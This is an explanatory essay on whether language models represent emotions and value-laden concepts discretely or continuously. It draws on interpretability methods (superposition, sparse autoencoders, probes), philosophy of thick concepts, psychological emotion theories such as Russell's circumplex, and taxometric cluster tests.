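# Discrete features or continuous geometry: how language models represent value-laden concepts

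## What does it mean to call a concept discrete or continuous?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a network gets from input to output, often by separating its internal activity into components that a person can name, such as one for French text and another for insults. Named components suit some concepts better than others. A sentence is usually either in French or not, but fear shades into anxiety and surprise, and cruelty comes in degrees. A researcher who finds one component for "fear" and another for "anxiety" may have found two separate things in the model or divided one continuous range in two.

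Psychologists have also argued for decades over whether human emotions are discrete or continuous. Some hold that fear, anger and joy are separate categories. Others treat them as regions of a continuous space whose main axes are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm). In both psychology and language model research, the words "discrete" and "continuous" cover several claims, and researchers often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

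### Directions in activation space

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. This vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, along which the concept's strength varies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a larger projection of the activation vector onto that direction means the model more strongly represents its input as furry. If the direction is written as a vector of length one, the projection is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries.

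The linear representation hypothesis generalises the example. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, a network's activity breaks down into features that one can understand independently, and each feature has its own direction. An activation vector is then a weighted sum,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. Their main argument for expecting this is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They also admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

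*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a different, formal version of the hypothesis, in which the network's state is an unweighted sum of concept vectors, so each concept is either present or absent. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A linear feature can also have more than one dimension. For example, the days of the week can lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

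### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another somewhat, but this works as long as few are active at once. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

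Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a numerical example using the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is f₁ + f₂, and projecting it onto f₁ gives 1.31 instead of the correct value, 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. Projecting onto the directions of the three inactive features gives −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero removes these errors.

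If features 1 and 3 are active instead, and feature 2's direction lies between theirs, the sum f₁ + f₃ points exactly along f₂, with length 0.62. The vector then reads as feature 2 at 0.62 and features 1 and 3 at only 0.19 each. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at 0.62, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the vector.

The problem is less severe in many dimensions than in two, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Levine cites a classical theorem about vectors built from k active features out of m possible ones. If the features' directions are chosen at random, such a vector can be recovered exactly once the dimension exceeds a constant times k·ln(m/k). For 100 active features out of a million, that threshold is about 920 times the constant, which is small compared with a million. The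 theorem assumes that the directions are already known.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers do not know them. They have a trained network and can record as many activation vectors as they like, and from those they must infer both the directions and the strengths. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, is their usual tool. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, write the underlying problem as

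minimise, over D and z ≥ 0:  Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

Here x is one activation vector, and the sum runs over all the vectors in the training set. The columns of the dictionary D are directions, and there are usually many more of them than x has entries. The code z contains one nonnegative number per column, which gives the amount of that direction to add. Dz is the rebuilt vector, and ‖x − Dz‖² is its squared distance from x. R(z) is the sparsity penalty, which is either the number of nonzero entries in z or their sum. The weight λ sets the tradeoff between the SAE's accuracy and the sparsity of the code. A latent is one column of D together with its entry in z. The word "feature" is best kept for the property of the model that the latent captures, if any.

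An SAE computes z = g(Wᵀx + b) rather than solving for z afresh on each input. Here W and b are learned weights and offsets, and g is a fixed rule that makes the code sparse. A ReLU rule replaces negative values with zero, while a TopK rule keeps only the k largest. Hindupur and colleagues show that the choice of g builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts. A ReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, and a TopK latent responds within a wedge of angles, so a concept with a different shape may be split across several latents or missed.

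In the pentagon example, the penalty R can make an SAE identify the wrong feature even when it has the five correct directions. Two codes rebuild the vector f₁ + f₃ perfectly: features 1 and 3 at strength 1, or feature 2 at strength 0.62. The second has a lower penalty whether R counts entries or adds them up, so the SAE will favour it and mark feature 2 as active when it was not. Levine asks more generally whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes a coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. This concern is stronger for a concept that varies smoothly along a curve, since there may be no short list of true directions to recover.

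### Probes, difference-of-means vectors and steering

Researchers who already have a concept in mind do not need a dictionary. They can fit a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to labelled examples. The probe computes a score w·x + b that should be high when, for example, the text is fearful. A difference-of-means vector takes even less fitting, since it is the average activation vector over fearful texts minus the average over neutral texts. An emotion vector is a vector of this kind for one named emotion. In steering, researchers add a multiple of such a vector to the model's activations while it runs, to see whether its output becomes more fearful.

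All of these yield a list of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues explain why the lists are not interchangeable. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while a probe is a rule for computing a reading from an activation vector. Suppose an engineer doubles one coordinate of every activation vector and halves the weights that later layers apply to it. The model still computes the same thing, but the displacement has doubled along that coordinate and the probe's weight has halved. A probe's accuracy at detecting fear is therefore weak evidence that adding its weights to the activations will make a model act afraid.

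None of these methods can show whether fear is a category. Each takes two groups of texts that a researcher has already separated and returns one line between them, no matter how many texts fall in between.

### Value-laden concepts

Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty thick, and contrast them with thin ones such as good, wrong and ought, which evaluate while describing very little. Väyrynen (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives the example of "selfish", which normally conveys that an act is bad but applies only if the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's. Value-laden concepts are a somewhat wider group that includes honesty and harm, as well as emotions, since calling a state fear ordinarily marks it as unpleasant and its object as a threat.

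Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in a thick concept can be separated. Separabilists think they can, at least in principle. Stephan Burton, for example, analyses a thick concept as "bad in a certain way" because of some particular instance of a described kind of conduct. Inseparabilists think a thick concept is a fusion with no such parts, and many of them rely on an argument by John McDowell. According to this argument, an outsider who cannot even imaginatively enter into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" could not work out which new cases insiders would call lewd, so no neutral description covers the same cases as the word. Väyrynen points out that this argument works only against separabilists who think the description alone determines where the word applies, a view that Burton's analysis does not require.

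The dispute has a geometric counterpart. If cruelty is separable inside a model, its representation might be a sum of a general "bad" direction and some descriptive ones, and subtracting the "bad" part would leave something that still picked out the right acts. If it is fused, what remained after the subtraction would no longer pick out those acts. McDowell's argument cannot settle which holds for a network, because it concerns what a speaker has to grasp to use a word. Context also complicates the search for a fixed evaluative part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers believe that a thick concept's valence can change with context. For example, a critic may praise a comedian for being rude.

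### Three questions in one

The word "discrete" is ambiguous, as a dispute in emotion psychology shows. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues described work by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner as the latest round in the debate over whether emotions are better described by categories or dimensions. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018), Cowen and Keltner replied that this framing conflates several questions, and they distinguished three.

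- **Dimensionality:** how many distinct kinds of variation does one need to account for the differences between emotional states?
- **Distribution:** do the states fall into clumps with little between them, or do gradients connect them? The 2018 reply calls this "structure"; the clearer name comes from Cowen, in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*.
- **Conceptualisation:** which vocabulary describes the space best, specific categories such as awe and disgust or general scales such as valence and arousal?

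Simulated data show that the number of dimensions and the presence of clusters are independent. If we draw ten thousand points, taking each of their 27 coordinates independently from the same bell curve, we need all 27 dimensions to describe them because no coordinate predicts another, but the points form a single cloud without gaps. If we instead draw points on a line, half of them near −2 and half near +2, with a spread of 0.5, one dimension is enough, but there are two clusters. Human data can resemble the cloud more than the line. In their study of reactions to short videos, Cowen and Keltner found at least 27 dimensions and a distribution that was "neither simply clustered nor uniform".

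Having many separate words for something also doesn't show whether the thing itself is discrete or continuous. Han and Adolphs use colour as an analogy in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*. Languages have many colour words, but perceived colour varies continuously along a few dimensions. The word "teal" is more useful than three coordinates to someone choosing paint, but that doesn't mean there is a gap between teal and green. Conversely, cats form a cluster in a model's activation space even though its directions are graded, because furriness, pointed ears and many other properties tend to be high together.

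Writers often conflate these questions. *What does music express?*, an article on musical emotion, says the main difference is that dimensional approaches assume continuity and categorical approaches assume discontinuity. By that definition, Cowen and Keltner's result fits neither approach, or both. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) are more accurate in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, where they write that dimensional schemes are compatible with clustering, because one can place points in a space and then ask whether they form clusters.

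Even when the questions are separated, their answers depend on the method used. The number of dimensions depends on the criterion for keeping one. Lin and colleagues recount how, from the same set of videos, researchers who kept every statistically reliable dimension got 27, while researchers who stopped once they had explained most of the variance got 3. The number also depends on whether one counts straight axes or degrees of freedom, since one number specifies a position on a circle but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. The evidence for clusters depends on method too. Two real groups of equal size and spread form a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so a histogram with one peak does not rule out categories. And a researcher who feeds a model only texts about terror and texts about calm will see a gap caused by the choice of texts.

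An SAE's output looks discrete, and the three questions help clarify in what sense. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so we can infer little from it about dimensionality. The pentagon, for example, had five directions in two dimensions. A latent's label, such as "fear", is vocabulary that someone chooses after training. As for distribution, a latent's strength can take any value from zero upwards. It is exactly zero on most inputs, so each latent does have an on state and an off state. But the encoder's threshold creates that boundary, and training can put the threshold through the middle of an unbroken cloud as readily as through a gap.

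So an SAE is discrete in that it has a list of separate latents, though each latent's value is graded. Such a list can describe a continuum. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers concepts that lie along a manifold, a curved or flat shape with few dimensions. In the best case, a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, and their strengths change smoothly as the activation vector moves along it. In another case, the latents divide the manifold among them, each responding to one stretch, so a reader who inspects them one at a time sees what look like separate concepts.

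## What do the rival theories of emotion claim?

Someone who meets a bear will probably breathe faster, widen their eyes, feel bad and agitated, and want to get away. Theorists of emotion mostly agree that such reactions often occur together, but they disagree about why. In basic emotion theory, a mechanism for fear triggers all of them. In appraisal theory, they result from the person's evaluation of the situation. In psychological construction, nothing specific to fear produces them, and fear is a category that people apply to the result. The circumplex model describes only the feeling, which it places on a circle whose axes are valence and arousal. A theory can be right about how feelings are arranged even if it is wrong about what causes them.

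### Basic emotion theory

The psychologist Paul Ekman once believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. He changed his mind after he and others found evidence that some facial expressions are universal. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman uses the word "basic" to make two claims. The first is that emotions such as fear and anger are separate states that differ in expression, physiology and typical causes. The second, which one can reject while accepting the first, is that evolution shaped these emotions to deal with recurring tasks such as escaping danger. His list contains anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, with contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe as possible additions.

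In Ekman's theory, an emotion such as anger is a family of related states that can differ in intensity and facial expression. Ekman and his collaborator Wallace Friesen described more than 60 anger expressions, all of which share lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. But Ekman does not propose that the boundaries between families are fuzzy, so the theory leaves little room for a gradual transition from anger to fear.

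He lists nine characteristics of basic emotions. Three of them (distinctive signals, physiology and causes) separate one emotion from another. The other six help separate emotions from moods and similar states: presence in other primates, coherence among responses, quick onset, brief duration, automatic appraisal and unbidden occurrence.

Ekman and his colleagues reported that anger, fear and disgust each have a distinct pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. They found similar patterns among the Minangkabau of Western Sumatra. They found no distinct pattern for enjoyment or surprise, and Ekman's explanation is that no particular action helped our ancestors survive in those states. That may be right, but it means a missing bodily pattern doesn't count against his theory.

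He is more firmly committed to the claim that each basic emotion must have its own pattern of brain activity, found in no other mental activity, although he admits that he is "reaching far beyond the data". He also predicts coherence between facial expression and bodily response in people who aren't suppressing their feelings.

Carroll Izard defended a related theory that made a stronger claim about development, that each emotion appears early in life. Ekman thinks that later work convincingly challenged Izard's evidence and that his own theory does not need the claim. Izard also treated each emotion as varying independently of the others, an assumption the circumplex model rejects.

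### How Russell obtained the circle

From the 1950s, psychologists who asked people to rate their moods usually applied factor analysis, a method for explaining the correlations among the ratings by a few underlying quantities. They typically found six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, thought their independence odd, since one would expect a sad person to be less elated. He proposed that two dimensions, pleasure and arousal, account for most of the variation, and that emotion words are spread around a circle in the plane they define.

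His first evidence came from judgments about words. He asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories, such as excitement, distress and contentment, and then to arrange the eight category names around a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted. He used the sorting to calculate an angle for each word, with pure pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. Happy fell at 7.8°, excited at 48.6°, tense at 92.8°, sad at 207.5° and calm at 316.2°.

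Because the first study had people use a circle, it couldn't show that a circle is the right shape. For the second study, Russell recruited 34 students who had never taken a psychology course and asked them to sort the same words into 4, 7, 10 and 13 groups of similar feelings. He counted two words as more similar the more often they shared a group, giving more weight to sorts with more groups. He then used multidimensional scaling, which places words so that the distances between them match their similarities as well as possible. The misfit, called stress, was 0.288 in one dimension, 0.073 in two and 0.053 in three. Russell stopped at two because further dimensions improved the fit only slightly. The words again formed a rough circle, although the procedure had not required one. A third arrangement, from direct ratings of pleasure and arousal, was nearly identical.

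The sorting also suggested that emotion words have no sharp boundaries. For example, 22 of the 36 students put "afraid" under distress and 11 put it under arousal. Ekman's answer to such evidence is that emotion words need not match emotional behaviour. That objection is reasonable for human fear but has less force for a language model, which learns its emotion concepts from text.

Russell also tested the model on reported feelings by having 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described their mood that day. For the 28 words (two of them replaced by synonyms), two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance and five for 58.9%. One of the three smaller components consisted of "angry" and "annoyed", and another mainly of "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid". These groupings might support basic emotion theory, but the five components correlated with one another, and two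 broader dimensions accounted for 70.3% of their variance. The plane therefore summarized these students' reports well, though it left more than half of the variation in ratings of the individual words unexplained.

### The cosine rule

The circumplex makes a numerical prediction about correlations. Let P stand for pleasure and A for arousal, and suppose that the two are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. An emotion at angle θ is then

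E = P cos θ + A sin θ

and the correlation between two emotions at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂ = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

Emotions 60° apart should correlate at 0.5, emotions 90° apart at zero, and opposites at −1. With Russell's angles, happy and excited are 40.8° apart, so their predicted correlation is 0.76. The predicted correlation for happy and sad is −0.94.

Real ratings also contain error and content not captured by the two dimensions. If pleasure and arousal account for 46% of the variance in each rating, and the rest is uncorrelated between words, every predicted correlation shrinks to 46% of its ideal value, so the 60° prediction falls from 0.50 to 0.23.

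Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes*, describe a more general test. If a variable is related to the plane, its correlations with the emotions, plotted in order around the circle, should form a cosine wave. They tested this with a personality scale measuring gregariousness, using reports from 395 students on 12 affect scales spaced 30° apart. The correlations did form a wave, though its peak was only 0.29. If the emotions were independent, there would be no reason to expect this smooth rise and fall.

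The cosine rule can hold whether or not states are spread evenly around the circle. Emotions bunched at 0°, 120° and 240° could satisfy it as well as a continuous ring could, so testing for clusters requires other methods.

### Turning the axes

David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed another pair of axes in 1985, Positive Affect and Negative Affect. Positive Affect runs from excited and elated to dull and sluggish, and Negative Affect runs from distressed and tense to calm. These axes lie at 45° and 135° relative to Russell's.

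Rotating the axes changes every emotion's coordinates but none of the angles between emotions. On Russell's axes, happy is at (0.99, 0.14) and excited is at (0.66, 0.75). On Watson and Tellegen's, they are at (0.80, −0.60) and (1.00, 0.06). The implied correlation between the two emotions, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, is 0.76 in both cases. The two descriptions imply the same correlation for every pair of emotions, so a table of correlations can't be used to choose between them. Russell called rotated versions complementary.

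Choosing between them takes another kind of evidence. *Dimensional Models*, a textbook chapter, reports that Watson and Tellegen put their axes through the densest clusters of words. This is a weak criterion, because the density depends on which words a researcher includes. Correlations with measures outside the circle may be more informative. When Yik and Russell compared their affect scales with a full set of personality scales, the two sets overlapped along a single line. That line was close to extraversion among the personality scales and fell at 35° on the affect circle, nearer to Watson and Tellegen's Positive Affect than to pure pleasure. But a modest correlation with personality doesn't establish that the brain computes Positive Affect as a separate quantity. An intervention that changed one axis and left the other alone would be stronger evidence. Similarly, the angles between emotion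 vectors in a language model may reveal a plane but can't show which axes, if any, the model uses.

### Are pleasant and unpleasant feelings opposites?

Watson and Tellegen's scales for positive and negative affect are nearly uncorrelated, and many researchers took this to mean that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, trace much of the result to the choice of items. Let x be pleasantness and y activation, both with a variance of 1. If the positive scale measures x + y and the negative scale measures −x + y, their covariance is

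−var(x) + cov(x, y) − cov(x, y) + var(y) = 0.

The scales turn out to be independent even though pleasantness and unpleasantness are exact opposites in the formula. The opposite of "elated" is "depressed", which is both unpleasant and inactive. "Tense" differs from "elated" in pleasantness but shares its high activation.

Measurement error also makes opposite feelings look less opposed than they are. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, and people who tend to agree with every item will appear both happier and sadder than others. Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey measured moods in several response formats to estimate and remove both kinds of error. The correction changed the correlation between happiness and sadness from −0.25 to −0.84. In a pilot study with 129 participants, Barrett and Russell found a correlation of −0.92 between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, using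 items balanced for activation.

Even after controlling for the tendency to agree, Tellegen, Watson and Lee Anna Clark estimated the correlation between Watson and Tellegen's scales at only −0.43. If the correlation is treated as the cosine of the angle between them, the scales are about 115° apart, which is closer to independent (90°) than to opposite (180°).

Russell and Carroll (1999) add that the correlation that bipolarity predicts depends on the items, the response format and the period people describe. Suppose, for example, that mood is normally distributed along a single scale. A happiness question records zero for every mood below the midpoint, and a sadness question records zero for every mood above it. The two scores then correlate at −0.47 instead of −1, because people who are happy to different degrees all have the same sadness score. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are also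 one-sided, so a weak correlation between a "happy" latent and a "sad" latent would not show that a model represents two separate quantities.

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued that separate systems evaluate the good and the bad in a situation. The systems often work against each other, but both can be active at once. The most direct evidence comes from mixed feelings. In 2001, Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and Cacioppo reported that people were more likely to say they felt both happy and sad just after watching the film *Life Is Beautiful* than just before it. Students were also more likely to report both feelings on graduation day than on an ordinary day. Happiness and sadness could still have a strongly negative correlation across people and occasions, since people could feel them separately on most days and together at a graduation.

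Defenders of a single scale can reply that the feelings alternate quickly, or that people are describing different aspects of the event. A graduate may judge that the ceremony is joyful and that leaving friends is sad, without having two feelings at the same instant. This is hard to rule out with questionnaires. Bipolar reports don't establish that there is only one system either, because two separate systems could feed into one overall feeling and produce the same reports. It seems that pleasant and unpleasant are close to opposites in most reports of current mood, and that the number of underlying systems remains open.

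### Psychological construction

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so the circumplex places them close together, and position on the circle alone cannot identify an emotion. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, concedes that his earlier model cannot adequately explain how fear, anger, jealousy and shame differ. He keeps pleasure and arousal as "core affect", a feeling that is always present and need not be about anything. In his revised account, emotions combine core affect with other processes.

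In Russell's example, Alice meets a bear. She perceives it as upsetting, her core affect changes, and she attributes the change to the bear. She also works out what the bear might do and decides to run. Each of these processes can occur alone or in other combinations. If she then notices that the whole pattern resembles her idea of fear, she experiences herself as afraid. Russell compares emotions to constellations, whose stars are real but whose grouping depends on the observer. He argues against a single fear mechanism partly on the grounds that fearful behavior varies so much. Alice might freeze when she is afraid of falling, speed up when she is afraid of missing a flight, and buy bonds when she is afraid of a fall in share prices.

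Russell's prediction is nearly the opposite of Ekman's. He expects no neural circuit, chemical or other biological marker to be unique to fear, and he expects expression, physiology, behaviour and feeling to be only loosely associated.

Lisa Feldman Barrett gives categorisation a larger role. *Solving the Emotion Paradox* (2006) proposes that people experience an emotion when they use their knowledge of emotions to categorise an affective feeling, much as they use colour concepts to divide up what they see. *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* contrasts this with the view that emotions are natural kinds, groupings that exist independently of our perception and whose members share properties or a common cause.

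Barrett's review of the evidence favours loose associations. Ekman relied on individual studies, but pooled analyses generally failed to find a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion. Two analyses of brain imaging studies associated fear with the amygdala, but only about 60% of the studies showed this association, and the amygdala also responds to novelty and uncertainty. Correspondences between facial behaviour and reported anger or sadness ranged from 0.34 to 0.52 in one set of results, while those among face, body and reported feeling for valence and intensity ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 in another.

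These results are evidence against a tightly coordinated package of responses for each emotion, though they don't prove that categorisation creates emotions. Distinct patterns may exist but go undetected because people suppress expressions, bodily responses run on different timescales, or laboratory stimuli are too weak to produce full fear. Barrett accepts that any of these explanations could be correct but finds it equally plausible that the distinct patterns do not exist. Heather Lench and colleagues later pooled experiments that induced emotions and claimed that the results supported discrete emotions. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) disputed that claim in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*. An average difference between the effects of fear and anger would not settle the matter, because Russell's theory also allows for one. Ekman's theory requires a pattern that recurs across cases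 of fear and is absent elsewhere.

### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates what an event means for them. A bear behind glass at a zoo looks much like a bear on a path but is less of a threat. The person may assess whether the event is new, whether it helps or obstructs a goal, and whether they can do anything about it. Klaus Scherer's "component process" definition, first proposed in 1982, treats an emotion as an episode in which several systems, including physiology, expression and feeling, change together in response to this evaluation.

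Appraisal theory is distinctive in predicting that changing the appraisal will change the emotion even when the event stays the same. Basic emotion theory can accommodate some of this, since Ekman includes automatic appraisal among his nine characteristics of basic emotions. The theories differ more over the states between familiar emotions. If every combination of appraisals can produce its own response, there may be many states without names. Scherer calls anger, sadness and fear "modal" emotions because their patterns of appraisal recur often. On this view, the space of emotions might have dense regions without firm boundaries between them.

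Barrett nevertheless groups Scherer's theory with the natural-kind views, because in it each pattern of appraisal sets off a characteristic pattern of response. As Barrett acknowledges, appraisal models allow for enormous variety in principle, so the classification depends on how strictly a particular model ties responses to named emotions.

### Are two dimensions enough?

Charles Osgood and colleagues had found three main dimensions of meaning before Russell proposed his circumplex. They used the semantic differential, in which people rate a word on scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. Across many languages, the ratings depended mostly on evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation and activity resemble valence and arousal, but the circumplex has no potency dimension.

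Russell knew of this third dimension. He and Albert Mehrabian had found a related one, from dominance to submission, in ratings of emotion words. Russell left it out because it explained little additional variance and because he thought it described the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, by contrast, Fontaine and colleagues (2007) characterised emotion words in three languages by how well 144 features applied to each. The features covered appraisals, bodily changes, expressions, action tendencies, subjective experience and attempts at regulation. The researchers found that they needed four dimensions to represent the similarities and differences between the words' feature profiles. These were, in order of importance, pleasantness, potency or control, arousal, and unpredictability.

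Arousal came third, so the two most important dimensions were pleasantness and control, not the pleasantness and arousal of Russell's plane. Control also helps separate fear from anger, since an angry person generally feels more able to act on the situation than a frightened one.

The results differ partly because the materials differed. Russell's 28 words included "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy", which widen the range of arousal, while Fontaine and colleagues asked directly about appraisals and actions, which made a control dimension more likely to emerge. Russell could still reply that appraisals and actions accompany the feeling but are not part of it. An appraisal theorist who counts them as components of the emotion has no reason to exclude them. More ratings of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement.

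## Do emotions form separate clusters when no labels are supplied?

Basic emotion theory predicts gaps between fear, anger and sadness, while the circumplex and constructionist theories do not require them. The cosine rule can hold with or without gaps, so psychologists look for groups in the data without using the emotion labels, then check whether the groups match the labels.

### Meehl's covariance test

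The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometrics, a family of methods for distinguishing a taxon (a category with a real boundary in the data) from a continuum. One of them, MAXCOV, uses changes in the covariance of two measurements between parts of a sample.

Suppose a researcher scores people on three signs of fear: a sense of threat, muscle tension and an urge to escape. Half of the people are afraid. Each sign averages 2 among them and 0 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Within a group, the signs are unrelated. They still covary in the whole sample, because frightened people tend to score high on all three. If a share p of people are afraid, the covariance between any two signs is

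p(1 − p) × 2 × 2.

In a sample split evenly between afraid and calm people, the covariance of the first two signs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. It is close to 0 when nearly everyone is afraid or nearly everyone is calm. The researcher doesn't know who is afraid, but can sort people by the third sign and compute the covariance of the first two among people with similar scores on the third.

Suppose instead that fear follows a single bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and that each sign equals a person's fear plus random error with a variance of 1. Knowing someone's score on the third sign reduces the variance of their fear from 1 to 0.5, whatever the score is. The covariance between the other two signs is therefore 0.5 at every score on the third.

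| Score on the third sign | Share afraid, if there are two groups | Covariance with two groups | Covariance with one continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

A peak therefore suggests a taxon and a flat curve suggests a continuum, but real curves are harder to read. The signs must separate the supposed groups well, and *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* gives the usual minimum as a difference of 1.25 standard deviations. At that minimum, the peak in the example would be only 0.39. The signs must also be much less correlated within the groups than in the whole sample, because correlation within the groups adds covariance that doesn't come from mixing them.

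Rare categories cause another difficulty. If only 5% of people were afraid, the peak would move up to a score of about 2.5 on the third sign. In a sample of 600, only about 13 people would score higher, and the falling side of the peak would depend on them. A skewed continuous measure can also produce a curve that rises towards one end, much as a rare category does.

For these reasons, researchers usually combine several procedures. In MAMBAC, they cut the sample at successive points along one sign and compare the average of another sign above and below each cut. They then simulate data from a categorical and a dimensional model, and calculate which simulation the real curves resemble more. This index, the CCFI, runs from 0 for a dimensional pattern to 1 for a categorical one, and values around 0.5 are inconclusive.

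### Latent classes and factors

The two cases in the table have the same means, variances and correlations over the whole sample. Each sign has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and each pair of signs correlates at 0.5. A latent-class model, which explains the correlations by membership in hidden groups, would fit these statistics perfectly, and so would a factor model, which explains the correlations by a hidden continuous quantity. More generally, a model with K classes can produce the same correlations as one with K − 1 continuous factors.

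Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, note that latent-class analysis assumes categories exist, and they recommend comparing its fit with that of continuous models. In their study of children's ideas about physical phenomena, they had theoretical reasons to expect at least two kinds of understanding, one of them the scientific view, but taxometric analysis of the same data was ambiguous.

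Researchers can learn more by modelling the shape of the distribution as well as its correlations. A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a sum of bell-shaped components, and a penalty for extra parameters helps to choose how many to keep. This can distinguish the two cases in the table if the sample is large enough. But a single skewed cloud may also take two or three components to fit, so the number of components isn't always the number of categories.

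### The dip test and cluster stability

Hartigan's dip test measures how far the distribution of a set of numbers is from having a single peak. The dip is the largest gap between the numbers' cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. A large dip with a small p-value is evidence of more than one peak.

The test needs one number per observation, but emotion data usually contain many ratings for each. One solution is to test the distances between all pairs of observations. If there are tight, well-separated clusters, observations in the same cluster will be close together and those in different clusters will be far apart, so the distribution of distances will have at least two peaks.

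Looking for separate peaks in the distances between pairs of points becomes a less sensitive test for clusters as the number of rating scales grows. Suppose the centres of two clusters lie 3 standard deviations apart, and people's answers on each of 23 scales contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The points would form two peaks along the line joining the centres. But the typical distance between two points would be about 6.8 within a cluster and 7.4 between clusters, with a spread of about 1 in both cases, so the distances would form a single peak.

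Researchers can also test whether clusters are stable by repeating the clustering on random subsamples and measuring how often the same cases end up together. A common measure of agreement between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Clusters that change with every subsample are probably noise, but stable clusters need not have gaps between them. K-means, for example, divides data into a preset number of groups so that cases lie as close as possible to the centre of their own group. When set to find two groups in a single cigar-shaped cloud, it will cut the cloud across the middle almost every time.

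### What taxometric studies usually find

Psychologists have mostly applied taxometrics to personality and mental disorders. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles, with more than 533,000 participants. It counted 38.9% of the findings as categorical, but the rate was much lower in more recent work. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) included only studies that compared real data with simulated categorical and dimensional data. Across 317 findings, dimensional results outnumbered categorical ones by five to one, and mental disorders were no more likely to appear categorical than normal variation was.

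The trend may reflect better methods. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 analyses from 14 taxometric studies of neurodevelopmental conditions. All five studies that tested whether ADHD as a whole is a category supported a continuum, as did both studies of language impairment. Most autism studies found a category, but all those that treated autism as a single disorder had at least partly merged people recruited in different ways, such as clinic patients and volunteers from the general population. Across all conditions, 20 of the 31 analyses with known or suspected merging gave categorical results, compared with 8 of the 54 where merging was unlikely.

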